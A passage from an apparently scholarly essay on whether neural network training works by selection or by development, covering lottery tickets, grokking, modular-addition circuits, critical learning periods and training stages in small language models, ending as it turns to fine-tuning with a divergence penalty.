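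Suppose a hidden neuron receives two independent inputs, with a weight of 0.1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. Its output weight is 0.1, and the correct output is always x₂. In Saxe and colleagues' terms, the mode for x₂ has a = 0 and b = 0.1, so u is zero. But a² + b² is 0.01, which is enough for the mode to grow. By the end of training, the neuron responds only to x₂.

This is construction, because training has changed what the neuron responds to. A selectionist could object that the connection to x₂ existed from the start, with a weight of zero, but in that sense every other combination of x₁ and x₂ was available too. The tangent-space version of the lottery ticket hypothesis has the same problem.

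### How far features move in practice

*Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (Geiger, Spigler and colleagues, 2019) varied a network's width h and multiplied its output by a factor α that ranged over 11 orders of magnitude. The kernel hardly changed during training when α√h was large. When α√h was around 1, the change was about as large as the original kernel, and at smaller values it was larger.

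Feature learning did not always help. With 10,000 training images, fully connected networks, in which every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, usually did better with lazy training. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image, did better on photographs with feature learning. Geiger and colleagues also cite later work in which a convolutional network trained on handwritten digits did better with feature learning at every amount of data tested. Halving the error took about four times as much data with feature learning and eight times as much with lazy training.

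Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when useful features appear. They trained an image classifier normally, then switched to its linear approximation, so that training could only reweight the features the network had at that moment. Switching after three or four epochs reduced the final error to at most a third of what it was when they switched at the start, and switching after 30 to 90 of the 200 epochs matched the result of ordinary training.

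A large learning rate does not seem to be the only reason the features moved, because in the first few epochs ordinary training still did better than the linear approximation when both used a very low learning rate. After this early period, the kernel kept changing at a slower, steady pace. As with the vision transformer in *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners*, much of the later learning may have reweighted features that earlier training had produced.

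Infinitely wide networks are a simpler case. In *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, Yang and Hu (2020) consider a broad family of rules for scaling the initial weights and learning rate as width increases. They prove that, over a fixed number of steps, under every rule that keeps the network's values bounded and lets it learn, either the features in the last hidden layer change or the network follows a fixed kernel, but never both. The usual rule, with a learning rate low enough to be stable, leads to a fixed kernel. Yang and Hu propose another that lets every layer change as much as possible.

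"Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks" compares fixed-kernel and feature-learning networks on Word2Vec, a task that involves learning a list of numbers for each word from the words that appear near it. The lists for American cities and states stayed essentially random with a fixed kernel, but separated into two groups with feature learning, more clearly in wider networks.

Networks of ordinary size can fall between these extremes. Woodworth and colleagues found that standard initial weights put several networks just outside the lazy regime. One of them, with 5,000 hidden neurons, misclassified about 1.4 per cent of handwritten digits. When they made the initial weights 50 or more times larger, the error rose to about 2.4 per cent, close to the 2.7 per cent from training only the output layer.

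Later work suggests that how features change matters as well as how much. *Global Convergence and Rich Feature Learning in L-Layer Infinite-Width Neural Networks* (2025) compares three scaling rules in networks of increasing width. Under the standard rule, features stayed close to their starting values. Under another, they moved but became more and more alike. Only Yang and Hu's rule produced features that moved and remained diverse.

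*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) argues that the division into lazy and rich regimes is too coarse. It proposes measuring how well training separates a network's internal responses to the categories that matter for the task, such as dogs and cats. It leaves transformers and recurrent networks, which process sequences step by step, to future work.

### Why rich does not mean constructed

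"Lazy" and "rich" describe how much the kernel changes, while "selection" and "construction" describe how a feature arose. Lazy training, which resembles ordinary regression, involves neither selection nor construction. Rich training can involve modes competing for a neuron, growth without competition, or a neuron coming to respond to something new. The kernel changes in all three cases.

For this reason, we can't tell even from Fort and colleagues' results how much of the early change was construction. Their network may have strengthened weak features that were already there, turned its neurons towards new ones, or done both. The Word2Vec result is better evidence of construction, because the lists of numbers for Texas and Ohio were random before training and so contained no distinction between states and cities for training to strengthen.

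Unlike lazy training, rich training is cumulative in Neander's sense, because each update changes the slopes that determine the next one. It can therefore produce complicated mechanisms, but selection and construction can both be cumulative. To find out which of them produced an induction head, we would need to check whether that head had a slight tendency to attend to the right tokens before training, and whether it outcompeted other heads.

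## Competition between circuits inside one network

Training can select among circuits only if the network already contains more than one candidate. A large network starts with millions of random weights, and some combinations of them are bound to be slightly useful by chance. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* treats these combinations as a pool of variation on which gradient descent acts as selection. Erden and Faltings make the same comparison in *Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) and *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025).

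On this account, training is a single round of selection, because nothing adds new variation to replace what selection removes. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* argues that the noise in stochastic gradient descent doesn't add variation either, since it only slightly changes the direction of selection from one batch of data to the next. Erden and Faltings use this lack of new variation to explain why a network that learns a second task often loses the first. Once training has used up the initial variation, the network can learn something new only by changing patterns that are already useful.

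They also mention a simpler reason that doesn't require a pool, which is that the loss for the second task doesn't measure performance on the first. Training can also produce responses that the network didn't start with. In the earlier example of a hidden neuron with two inputs, the neuron began with a weight of zero on one input and ended up responding to that input alone. So we need evidence about what random networks contain and how much of it lasts through training.

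### Lottery tickets

Engineers can often remove, or prune, 90 per cent of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate. But if they give the remaining connections new random values and start again, the small network usually learns badly. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried going back to the original random values instead:

1. Give a network random weights and save a copy of them.
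2. Train the network.
3. Remove the weights that ended up smallest, for example a fifth of them.
4. Set the remaining weights back to their saved values and train again.

They repeated the last three steps many times. In a network with 266,000 weights that recognizes handwritten digits, about seven rounds left 21 per cent of the weights. This smaller network reached its lowest loss on held-out images 38 per cent earlier than the full network did. The same connections with new random values took 2.5 times as long and were half a percentage point less accurate. Subnetworks like this one are the winning tickets of the lottery ticket hypothesis.

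The experiment shows that the full network contained a good starting point. It doesn't show that the network contained a good circuit, because the ticket still had to train before it could recognize digits. If its weights had been nearly right from the start, they should have moved less than other weights during the original training, but they moved further. (This may partly reflect the method, since removing small weights favors the ones that grew.)

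Suppose Sober's school had admitted only children who would learn to read quickly. The admission rule would explain why everyone in the class learned quickly, but the teaching would still explain how each child came to read. A winning ticket in Frankle and Carbin's experiments is like one of these children, and the engineer selects it by pruning. Frankle and Carbin also conjecture that gradient descent itself finds and trains a well-initialized subnetwork, but they say that they haven't tested this.

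It is also hard to say what makes a starting point good. In the later layers, the weights that survived pruning tended to be large at the start. But removing the smallest weights before any training worked even worse than giving a winning ticket new random values. Drawing those new values from the ones that winning tickets had started with did not help much either, because it mattered which connection had which value.

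The exact values mattered less. Adding random noise half as large as the spread of the weights barely changed a ticket's accuracy, and tickets with noise three times the spread still did better than tickets with newly drawn values. The sign of each weight, which *Find A Winning Sign* (2025) emphasizes, could help explain this. For weights drawn from a bell curve, the smaller noise would flip about 15 per cent of the signs and the larger noise about 40 per cent, while drawing new values would flip half. These results fit the idea that signs matter, but they don't rule out a role for size.

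### Starting points that training has to make

The original recipe doesn't always work. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tried it on larger networks with standard training settings:

| Network | Full network | Pruned, original values | Pruned, new random values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, handwritten digits | 98.3% | 98.2% | 97.5% |
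| VGG-16, small photographs | 93.7% | 90.9% | 91.0% |
| ResNet-50, large photographs | 76.1% | 73.7% | 73.4% |

For the two larger networks, the original values were hardly better than new ones. But when Frankle and colleagues reset the surviving weights to their values from shortly after training began, they found subnetworks that could reach full accuracy. These starting points emerged during early training, so we can't explain them as variants that the random initialization supplied.

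This pruning method may have missed winning tickets that were present at initialization. Resetting the weights to their original values did work for VGG-16 when the learning rate was lower or rose gradually at the start. So whether a set of random weights is a good starting point can depend on the training procedure.

Frankle and colleagues also trained two copies of the same random network on the same data in different orders. If the initialization had already determined which circuits would win, we might expect the copies to end up much alike. To check, they mixed the two sets of final weights in different proportions. For every network except the smallest, some mixtures did no better than random guessing. But if the copies shared the first part of their training, the mixtures were about as accurate as the copies themselves. The shared part had to last for about 3 per cent of training for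 one small residual network and 20 per cent for ResNet-50. The pruned networks reached full accuracy only when mixtures of their trained copies were also about as accurate as the copies.

Mixing weights is an indirect way to compare circuits, since two networks can compute the same thing with different weights. Still, these results make it unlikely that the random weights alone determine the outcome in large networks. In *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) report that many later studies have supported the hypothesis experimentally and theoretically, but they list scaling it up among the open problems.

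### Good circuits with untrained weights

Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, searched a large random network for a good circuit without changing its weights. They gave every connection a score, used only the connections with the highest scores, and adjusted the scores by gradient descent. The subnetwork they found classified photographs as well as a trained ResNet-34, a standard network with more weights.

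This is selection among connections in a fairly strict sense, because each connection keeps its initial weight and the process only determines whether it is used. But the subnetwork was present at the start only as one of an enormous number of possible subnetworks. Even 100 connections allow about 10²⁹ ways of keeping exactly half. To explain how this particular subnetwork was found, we have to describe how the scores were trained.

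The result doesn't show that ordinary training finds such subnetworks, because ordinary training changes the weights. The random network contained a good circuit that could be found by switching connections off, whereas Frankle and Carbin's network contained a good starting point for training the weights.

### Which circles survive

To watch selection happen, we need candidates that we can identify before training. Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, found some in networks that learn modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. Their networks learned sums on a 59-hour clock.

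Such a network represents each number by a list of 128 values, and earlier work had shown that training arranges these lists in circles. One circle might place the numbers in order, like the hours on a clock face. Another might go three hours round for each step from one number to the next. In general, the circle with frequency k puts the number t at

(cos(2πkt/59), sin(2πkt/59)).

The random starting values contain a faint trace of all 29 circles of this kind, and Ding and colleagues call the strength of each trace the circle's signal. By the end of training, typically only three to five circles remain, and the signals of the others have fallen almost to zero.

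A frequency is more likely to survive if its signal is strong at the start of training. Ding and colleagues took ten sets of starting values for the numbers and trained 50 networks from each, with different random weights in the rest of the network. The correlation between a frequency's initial signal and how often it survived was 0.85. They then changed the initial signal of one frequency and left the others alone. The frequency survived almost every time when its signal was much stronger than the rest, and rarely when it was much weaker. This is better evidence than the correlation because it shows that the initial signal affects survival.

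Frequencies whose signals grew fastest, or shrank least, in the first four steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier using both measures separated survivors from non-survivors with 83.8 per cent accuracy. If four of the 29 frequencies survive, however, predicting that every frequency will die is right 86 per cent of the time, so the classifier's accuracy is not very informative unless the test used similar numbers of survivors and non-survivors.

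More resources also allowed more circles to survive, whether they came from longer lists of values or from weaker weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. With no weight decay, every frequency survived and the network failed to generalize to sums it hadn't seen.

Ding and colleagues lean towards the view that a good circle was present at the start, rather than only a good starting point for one. They point out that when each list has at least 59 values, a suitable projection of the random lists gives a perfect circle. Networks whose lists stayed fixed at their random values also did much better on new sums once the lists were longer than 59. But by the same mathematics, other projections give a perfect square, or a circle with the numbers in a scrambled order. As with the functions available to a lazy network, the circle's availability doesn't explain why training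 arrived at it.

They also tested whether frequencies that already looked more circular were more likely to survive, but the results were inconclusive. A strong trace predicts survival, and training then turns that trace into a clean circle. Selection may therefore explain why a network uses frequency 7 rather than frequency 12, but not how the numbers came to lie around the circle.

### Rivals that need each other

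Ding and colleagues describe the circles as species in an ecosystem, so they tried to fit their signals with Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use for predators and prey. If x is the number of prey and y the number of predators,

dx/dt = αx − βxy
dy/dt = δxy − γy.

The terms containing xy represent encounters between the two species. With 29 frequencies, there are 435 products of two signals (including squares), and each has its own coefficient in every frequency's equation. The equations closely fitted the measured rates of change, but when Ding and colleagues used them to predict a whole training run, the errors built up and the predictions failed.

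A simpler equation without the products did better:

dxᵢ/dt = Σⱼ aᵢⱼxⱼ + bᵢ.

Here aᵢⱼ measures how the signal of frequency j affects the growth of frequency i. A negative value suggests competition and a positive one cooperation, and both occurred. Most coefficients could be zero without spoiling the predictions. Ding and colleagues fitted only the first 1,000 steps of training, because after that the gradient on the lists had almost vanished and weight decay caused most of the change.

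The simpler equation is less like ecology than it looks, because a frequency with no signal can still grow, through bᵢ or the other frequencies. In the predator–prey equations, a population of zero stays at zero, since a species with no members can't reproduce. Missing frequencies also grew in the networks. Ding and colleagues removed every frequency at the start except the one that had ended up strongest in an earlier run, and the network finished with four circles, so it must have rebuilt at least three. This result is hard to reconcile with the view that training only uses up an initial pool of variation.

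The circles also depend on one another. In a finished network, keeping only one circle made the sums fail, keeping two left a large loss, and keeping three brought the loss close to zero. But a network that started with only the two strongest frequencies from an earlier run learned the task with just those two, while one that started with two random frequencies ended up with at least three. A frequency's chance of surviving therefore depends on which others are available.

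### Why generalization can come late

Modular addition is also a standard example of grokking, in which a network suddenly improves on new examples long after it has fitted its training data. The network seems to memorize the sums before it learns the rule.

*Explaining Grokking through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) attributes grokking, a delayed jump in test accuracy, to competition between a memorizing circuit and a generalizing one. Both can fit the training data, but the generalizing circuit does so with smaller weights, so weight decay favors it. The network memorizes first because it learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

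A small model shows how the takeover could work. Suppose each circuit has two weights of equal size, w₁ and w₂, and adds e·w₁w₂ to the output on the training examples, where the correct output is 1. Efficiency e is 1 for the memorizing circuit and 4 for the generalizing one. To produce the answer alone, the memorizing circuit needs both weights to be about 1, while the generalizing circuit needs them to be only about 0.5. If r is the remaining error and λ is the strength of weight decay, each circuit's contribution grows at the rate

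2(er − λ).

Let λ be 0.01, and suppose the memorizing circuit has already fitted the data. The memorizing circuit stops growing when the error falls to 0.01. The generalizing circuit still grows at that error, at a rate of 0.06, doubling about every 12 units of time. The generalizing circuit can keep growing until the error reaches 0.0025, where the memorizing circuit shrinks by half about every 46 units. The circuits compete much as two strains of bacteria do in a slow trickle of broth, where the strain that can grow on thinner broth displaces the other.

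The model may also explain why the change looks sudden. The generalizing circuit takes about 77 units of time to grow from 0.1 to 10 per cent of the output, and for most of that time the network's answers to new examples hardly improve.

In Varma and colleagues' account, a memorizing circuit has to store every example, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, whereas a circuit that implements the rule needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Below some critical number of examples, memorizing should therefore need smaller weights than the rule. A network that has learned the rule should then go back to memorizing if it is trained further on fewer examples than that. Varma and colleagues found that networks did this, and called it "ungrokking". We would expect this reversal if the two circuits compete.

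Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, explain grokking differently. A network that begins in the lazy regime first fits the training data with its initial features, which may suit the task badly. Later its features change, and it generalizes to new examples. Kumar and colleagues produced grokking this way in a small network with one hidden layer and no weight decay. By scaling the network's output, they controlled how quickly its features changed and therefore how late it generalized.

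Weight decay can't have caused the jump in that network, so Varma and colleagues' account doesn't cover every case of grokking. But it may still be right about modular addition, where Ding and colleagues found that networks without weight decay failed to generalize.

The two accounts can also describe the same network, if we call its early lazy solution the memorizing circuit and its later features the generalizing one. Selection can explain why the generalizing circuit took over if it already existed as a small rival while the network was memorizing. If the later features instead formed by changing the earlier ones, one circuit did not displace another, and a developmental explanation fits better. Ungrokking doesn't fully settle which happened, because the network may have built a new memorizing circuit rather than revived the old one.

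### Strategies with shared parts

Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transient Nature of In-Context Learning*, studied two competing strategies that overlap. They trained small transformers to label an image after seeing a series of labeled images. One strategy is in-context learning, in which the network finds the matching image earlier in the series and copies its label, much as an induction head copies a token. This ability appeared during training and later faded.

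A hybrid strategy replaced in-context learning. The network had stored each image's usual label in its weights, but it used that label only if it appeared somewhere in the series. Suppose an image usually has the label 7, but this series pairs it with 4 and pairs a different image with 7. In-context learning gives the answer 4, while the hybrid strategy gives 7.

The two strategies competed but shared parts of their circuits. In-context learning couldn't appear quickly without the hybrid strategy slowly developing at the same time. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition". They built a simple mathematical model of it to find conditions in which in-context learning appears and lasts.

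The hybrid strategy replaces in-context learning as the main way the network performs the task, which resembles selection if we compare whole strategies. But the parts that the two strategies share persist and come to do a somewhat different job. Training keeps these parts and changes how they work together, which is closer to rebuilding than to selection.

### When selection explains the winner

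Selection is a good explanation of which circuit wins if we can tell the candidates apart before we know the result. We can do this for the circles in modular addition because their frequencies are defined mathematically, independently of training. Selection explains winning tickets less well, because Frankle and Carbin could identify them only by training the network and seeing which weights ended up large. Saying that these tickets won can't explain the outcome if we used the outcome to define them.

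The candidates must also last long enough for us to follow them. A frequency remains the same frequency while its signal grows or shrinks, but a random pattern of weights may change beyond recognition. One candidate's success must also come at another's expense, which Garson too requires for selection. Weight decay and limited space create this kind of competition. Changeux and Edelman faced the same problem when they had to say what was competing in the brain.

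Even when all of this holds, selection does not explain the starting traces. To explain a finished circle, we also need the random initial values that left a trace of it, the updates that cleaned up that trace, and the updates that trained the rest of the network to use the circle.

The same approach could work for induction heads. Suppose head 5 learns to copy every time we train a certain model. We could return to the initialization, weaken whatever slight tendency head 5 has to attend to the right tokens, and train again. If head 9 learns to copy instead, the two heads were probably competing, and head 5's early advantage explains why it originally became the copying head rather than head 9. We would still need the updates to explain how either head learned to copy.

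## Stages, order and critical periods in training

To explain how a head learned to copy, we have to follow it through training, much as an embryologist follows a growing embryo. A network has no genome, but training would still resemble development in more than name if it had these features:

- The same stages occur in the same order whenever similar networks train on similar data.
- Later structures depend on earlier ones, so preventing an early structure prevents or damages a later one.
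- A disturbance does lasting harm during some periods of training and little harm during others.
- Networks reach much the same outcome despite small disturbances, such as different random starting values.

### The stages of a small language model

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in the training of a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. They tracked a single number rather than starting from particular abilities. This number, the local learning coefficient, measures how much the parameters can vary near their current values without raising the loss.

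Suppose the loss depends on one parameter w and is lowest when w is zero. If the loss is w², it stays below a small value ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε. Making ε 10,000 times smaller makes this range 100 times narrower. If the loss is w⁴, the range becomes only 10 times narrower, and if w has no effect on the loss, the range doesn't shrink at all. With many parameters, the volume of the low-loss region shrinks roughly as

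V(ε) ∝ ε^λ,

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It is ½ for w², ¼ for w⁴ and 0 for an unused parameter, and for w₁² + w₂⁴ the values add up to ¾. It doesn't measure how steep the valley is, since 5w² gives the same λ as w². It is more like a count of the parameters that matter, so Hoogland and colleagues also treat it as a measure of the model's complexity.

They estimated λ by taking small, noisy steps around the current parameters and measuring how much the loss rose on average. Then they divided training at the points where the curve of λ briefly levelled off, and looked for changes in the model on either side:

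| Training steps | What changed |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | The model learned which token usually follows the current one |
| 900–6,500 | It learned common sequences of three or four tokens and began to use information about position |
| 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads began to form |
| 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads formed, and the model got much better at using context |
| 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

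Training runs with different random starting values divided into similar stages, which is evidence that the order is repeatable. Hoogland and colleagues don't claim that other architectures or data would produce the same stages. Although their title includes the word "drives", they leave to future work whether changes in λ cause changes in the model.

The heads that later formed the induction circuit began to work together between steps 900 and 6,500, before any measurable change in what they attended to. This is some evidence that the two halves of the circuit start weak and develop together.

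The reason for looking at λ comes from Bayesian statistics, in which a learner spreads its belief over many possible parameter values instead of holding just one set. With n examples, belief concentrates on the region with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ ln n,

if we leave out smaller terms. Suppose one region has a loss of 1.00 and a λ of 10, while another has a loss of 0.99 and a λ of 20. The simpler region wins until there are about 9,100 examples, after which belief shifts to the more accurate one. But gradient descent is not Bayesian inference, so this is only an analogy. A shift of this kind also raises λ, whereas λ fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Hoogland and colleagues regard explaining such falls as an open problem.

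### Doesn't any gradual process have stages?

We can divide any steady process into stages, in the sense that a bath is a quarter full before it is half full. Even a sudden change may come from the way we measure. Suppose a model's chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50 to 90 per cent. Its chance of getting all ten tokens of an answer right then rises from 0.1 to 35 per cent, with most of that rise near the end.

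The stages of the small language model are not purely arbitrary, because Hoogland and colleagues used λ to find the boundaries, and most of these roughly matched changes in separate measures. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the choice of measure explained the sudden changes found in BERT, a language model that learns by predicting words hidden from it. The changes remained when the researchers used continuous measures, and when they plotted the results against the size of the weights instead of the number of steps.

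But a process can change suddenly without being developmental, as water does when it freezes. We also need to know whether the later stages require the earlier ones.

The second head in the induction circuit needs information that an earlier layer writes. It is less clear whether a model has to learn common pairs of tokens before it can form the circuit. It may learn them first only because they are easy to learn and lower the loss quickly.

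### Suppressing an early attention pattern

Chen and colleagues tested by experiment whether a later stage of training depends on an earlier one. As BERT trains, some of its attention heads start to focus on grammatically related words. If the hidden word is "nests", for example, one head may attend to the adjective "ugly" and another to the verb "builds". This pattern appeared abruptly after about 20,000 training steps. Soon afterwards, the model improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether it gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a very similar ungrammatical one.

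The sequence alone doesn't show that the model needed the pattern to learn grammar. Children get their first teeth before they learn to read, but a child without teeth could still learn to read. Embryologists test whether one stage depends on another by disrupting the earlier one. In a normal frog embryo, the lens forms after the early retina. In 1901 Hans Spemann destroyed the part of an embryo that would have become the retina, and no lens formed in front of it, which showed that the lens depended on the early retina.

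Chen and colleagues interfered by adding a term to the loss:

L + c Σ γ(i, j).

Here L is the usual loss, γ(i, j) is the strongest attention between two grammatically related words i and j, and the sum covers all such pairs in the text. A positive c penalizes the attention pattern, and a negative c rewards it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three runs were:

| Training | Loss on hidden words | BLiMP accuracy |
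|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 74% |
| Pattern rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training also prevented the sharp improvement in grammar. However, the suppressed model still scored 17 percentage points above chance on BLiMP, where guessing would score 50 per cent, compared with 24 points above chance for the ordinary model. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar therefore needs qualifying. They acknowledge that the suppressed model eventually learned other ways to represent some of the necessary information.

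Suppressing the pattern throughout training also poses a problem, because the penalty was still in force when the model was tested. A word's grammatical neighbors are often the best clues to what it is, so the model may have done badly because it could not use them, not because it had failed to learn something earlier.

The runs with temporary suppression avoid this problem. Under the penalty, the model began to develop an alternative strategy after about 6,000 steps. If the researchers removed the penalty well before then, the usual pattern still appeared, sometimes sooner. If they removed it much later, the pattern never rose suddenly as it usually does. Since the penalty was gone, the earlier training must have changed the network in a way that made the pattern harder to learn. The worst results came from removing the penalty while the alternative strategy was emerging.

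Suppressing the pattern for 3,000 steps gave a small benefit that was no longer significant in longer runs. The benefit still fits Chen and colleagues' view that the two strategies compete, and that learning the grammatical pattern too early can hinder the other strategy. If they are right, structures depend on one another during training, as in an embryo, but strategies also compete.

Removing the pattern from a finished model would not have answered the same question, because a finished model may rely on a part that it could have learned to do without. Comparing ordinary runs would not have answered it either. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between the strength of the pattern and the models' abilities across runs with different random starting values, perhaps because all the models had enough of it.

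### Blurred images and critical periods

Kittens that spent their first months with one eye covered had poor vision in that eye even after it was uncovered. Covering an adult cat's eye for the same length of time does much less harm. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for a similar critical period in networks that classify small photographs.

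In one experiment, researchers blurred images by shrinking them from 32 × 32 pixels to 8 × 8 and enlarging them again. They trained a network on the blurred images for varying numbers of epochs, then on sharp images for another 160, the same number they used to train a comparison network on sharp images alone. If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never fully recovered, and its final error was up to three times that of the comparison network.

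They also blurred the images for just 40 epochs, starting at different points in training. The blur did the most harm when it began at around epoch 30, when the network would normally have been improving fast. The same blur did little or no harm later in training. Experiments on kittens with 10 to 12 days of deprivation gave a curve of similar shape.

Not every early disturbance had this effect:

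| Early disturbance | Lasting harm |
|---|---|
| Blurred images | Severe |
| Random noise in place of images | Milder |
| Upside-down images | Almost none |
| Class labels swapped around | Almost none |

Blurred photographs did more harm than noise. Achille and colleagues' explanation is that the network learns nothing about photographs from noise, but learns from blurred ones that photographs contain no fine detail. Upside-down photographs still have edges and textures, so most of what the network learns from them remains useful.

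The critical period also occurred in other kinds of network and with a constant learning rate, so shrinking training steps alone don't explain it. It was more pronounced in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports the same effect of depth in networks with two input pathways, which are closer to an animal with two eyes.

To find out what had changed inside the network, Achille and colleagues measured its Fisher information, which is how much a slight change in its weights would affect its predictions. In ordinary training, the middle layers mattered most. After a long period of training on blurred images, the higher layers mattered more, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even when the images became sharp. If the blur ended early, the network could still reorganize. This is further evidence that early training affects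 which features a network can easily build later.

The total Fisher information rose early in training and then fell, and the network was most sensitive to blur when the total was high. Achille and colleagues compare this with the growth and pruning of synapses in monkeys. That would suggest selection among connections, as in Changeux's theory, but the total can fall without any pruning. For a network that chooses between two classes, each weight's Fisher information is

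p(1 − p)(dz/dw)²,

where p is the probability it gives to one class and z is the output that determines p. If p goes from 0.5 to 0.99, the first part falls from 0.25 to about 0.01. The total can therefore fall 25-fold because the network has become more confident, even if every connection affects z as much as before.

### Similar arrangements from different starting points

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) re-examined the small language model that Hoogland and colleagues had studied. They wanted to see how its overall organization takes shape, much as biologists map how an embryo's cells differentiate.

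They made random changes to the weights of one attention head at a time and measured how the loss changed. If the changes that raised the overall loss tended to raise the loss on a particular token even more, they inferred that the head helps to predict that token. If those changes tended to raise the token's loss less, or lower it, they inferred that the head works against predicting it. The model has 16 heads, so each token, taken in its context, gets a list of 16 numbers. They then used a method called UMAP to place tokens with similar lists near each other on a flat map.

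The map is long and thin. Early in training, different kinds of token are mixed together. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, while the induction heads form, tokens that complete a repeated sequence separate towards one side. Wang and colleagues also noticed a "spacing fin" made up of spaces that follow other spaces, with longer runs further out. The model seems to have learned to count consecutive spaces, but how it does so is still unknown.

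They trained the model four times, with different random starting values and a different data order each time. Different heads performed induction in different runs, but the maps looked very similar. This is compatible with Frankle and colleagues' finding that averaging the weights of two trained copies of a network can give a network that performs worse than either copy, because networks can share an overall organization without having matching weights.

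Wang and colleagues call this organization a "body plan", but the points on the map represent pieces of text, not parts of the network. All four models had the same architecture and learned from the same kind of text, which probably accounts for much of the similarity. Wang and colleagues warn that UMAP can distort distances, that the fin may depend on how the text was divided into tokens, and that larger models may differ.

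Reaching a similar outcome from different starting points is also weak evidence of development on its own. A ball released anywhere in a bowl ends up at the bottom, and natural selection has produced similar eyes in octopuses and humans.

Erden and Faltings think neural networks lack much of what matters in biological development. They compare standard machine learning to the twentieth-century theory of evolution that left development out, and propose designs that borrow mechanisms from developing organisms, such as connections that regulate other connections. This doesn't conflict with the evidence from blurred images, because a network can have a critical period without anything like the mechanisms that build an embryo's organs.

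### Do networks learn in the same order as children?

Infants learn in stages to judge whether one block will support another. According to the psychologist Renée Baillargeon, at three months they expect a block to stay up if it touches another block at all. At about five months they expect it to stay up only if it is on top. At six and a half months they also consider how much the blocks overlap, and at twelve and a half months they take shape into account.

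Schulze Buschoff, Schulz and Binz (2022), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Captures How Children Learn About Physics*, trained a network to predict what happens next in 100,000 short videos of blocks. They then used a method from infant research to measure whether the network's surprise score was higher for impossible events than for possible ones. The difference grew fastest for the contact rule, followed by position, overlap and shape, the order in which infants learn them.

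The same researchers later reached the opposite conclusion in *The Acquisition of Physical Knowledge in Generative Neural Networks* (2023). They now measured surprise by how poorly the network's prediction fitted a new frame, rather than by how much the frame changed the network's internal estimate of the scene. By this measure, the network learned three of the four rules, all at about the same rate, and did second best on shape, the rule that infants learn last. Results for other kinds of event and for networks of different capacity did not match children's development either.

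The earlier match may have depended on the measure of surprise. A faster-growing difference also doesn't necessarily mean that the network learned the rule earlier, because some violations may be more surprising than others.

Even if infants and networks reliably learned the rules in the same order, that would not show that they learn in the same way. It is easier to see whether two blocks touch than how their weight is distributed, so very different learners might master the rules in the same order. A different order would not show that training isn't developmental either, since tadpoles and chicks both develop but go through different stages.

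### What kind of history explains a network?

Naomi Saphra, one of Chen's co-authors, argues in *Interpretability Creationism* (2023) that to understand a network we should study how it develops during training as well as its final state. Her example is a small bird that feeds a cuckoo chick. We can see that the bird has been tricked once we consider how the cuckoo's behavior evolved, but for centuries Europeans thought the bird was welcoming an honored guest. Saphra thinks that without a similar history of a network, we can't easily tell a useful analysis from a pleasing story.

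The cuckoo's history is one of selection, in which cuckoos that got other birds to raise their young left more descendants. Saphra accepts that stochastic gradient descent is not literally evolution, and for a network she wants a history of its own training. That history is mostly developmental, though it can also include selection if strategies compete inside the network, as they seem to in BERT.

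We can sometimes find out what a part does without knowing its history. More than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, William Harvey worked out that the heart pumps blood around the body. But history can explain parts that make little sense in the finished system. Chen and colleagues suggest that some structures in a network may be like the human tailbone, left over from an earlier stage when they were useful. If we examined only the finished network, we might invent a use for such a structure or dismiss it as an accident.

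A history that only lists what happened in order can also be just a pleasing story. We would have more reason to believe that a structure was left over from an earlier stage if preventing it from forming early in training damaged what the network learned next, but removing it at the end of training made no difference.

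## Fine-tuning as picking out or as building abilities

Most language models go through several kinds of training. The long first stage, pretraining, teaches the model to predict the next token. Fine-tuning then trains it on a smaller set of examples, such as good answers to questions. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own answers. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often set the reward by checking the final answer or running the code.

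All of these stages use gradient descent, but the later ones start from a network that already has many abilities. Gan and Isola's random variants of trained models suggest that many other useful abilities are within a small change of the trained model. So if, after reinforcement learning, a model solves equations it used to get wrong, training may have taught it a method or made it use one it already had.

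### Reweighting answers

Suppose an engineer wants answers that earn more reward but doesn't want the model to change too much. For a given question, let π₀(y) be the original model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the reward. A common approach is to maximize

Σ π(y)r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π₀(y)].

The first sum is the average reward. The second is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and grows as they diverge. The number β sets the size of the penalty for diverging.

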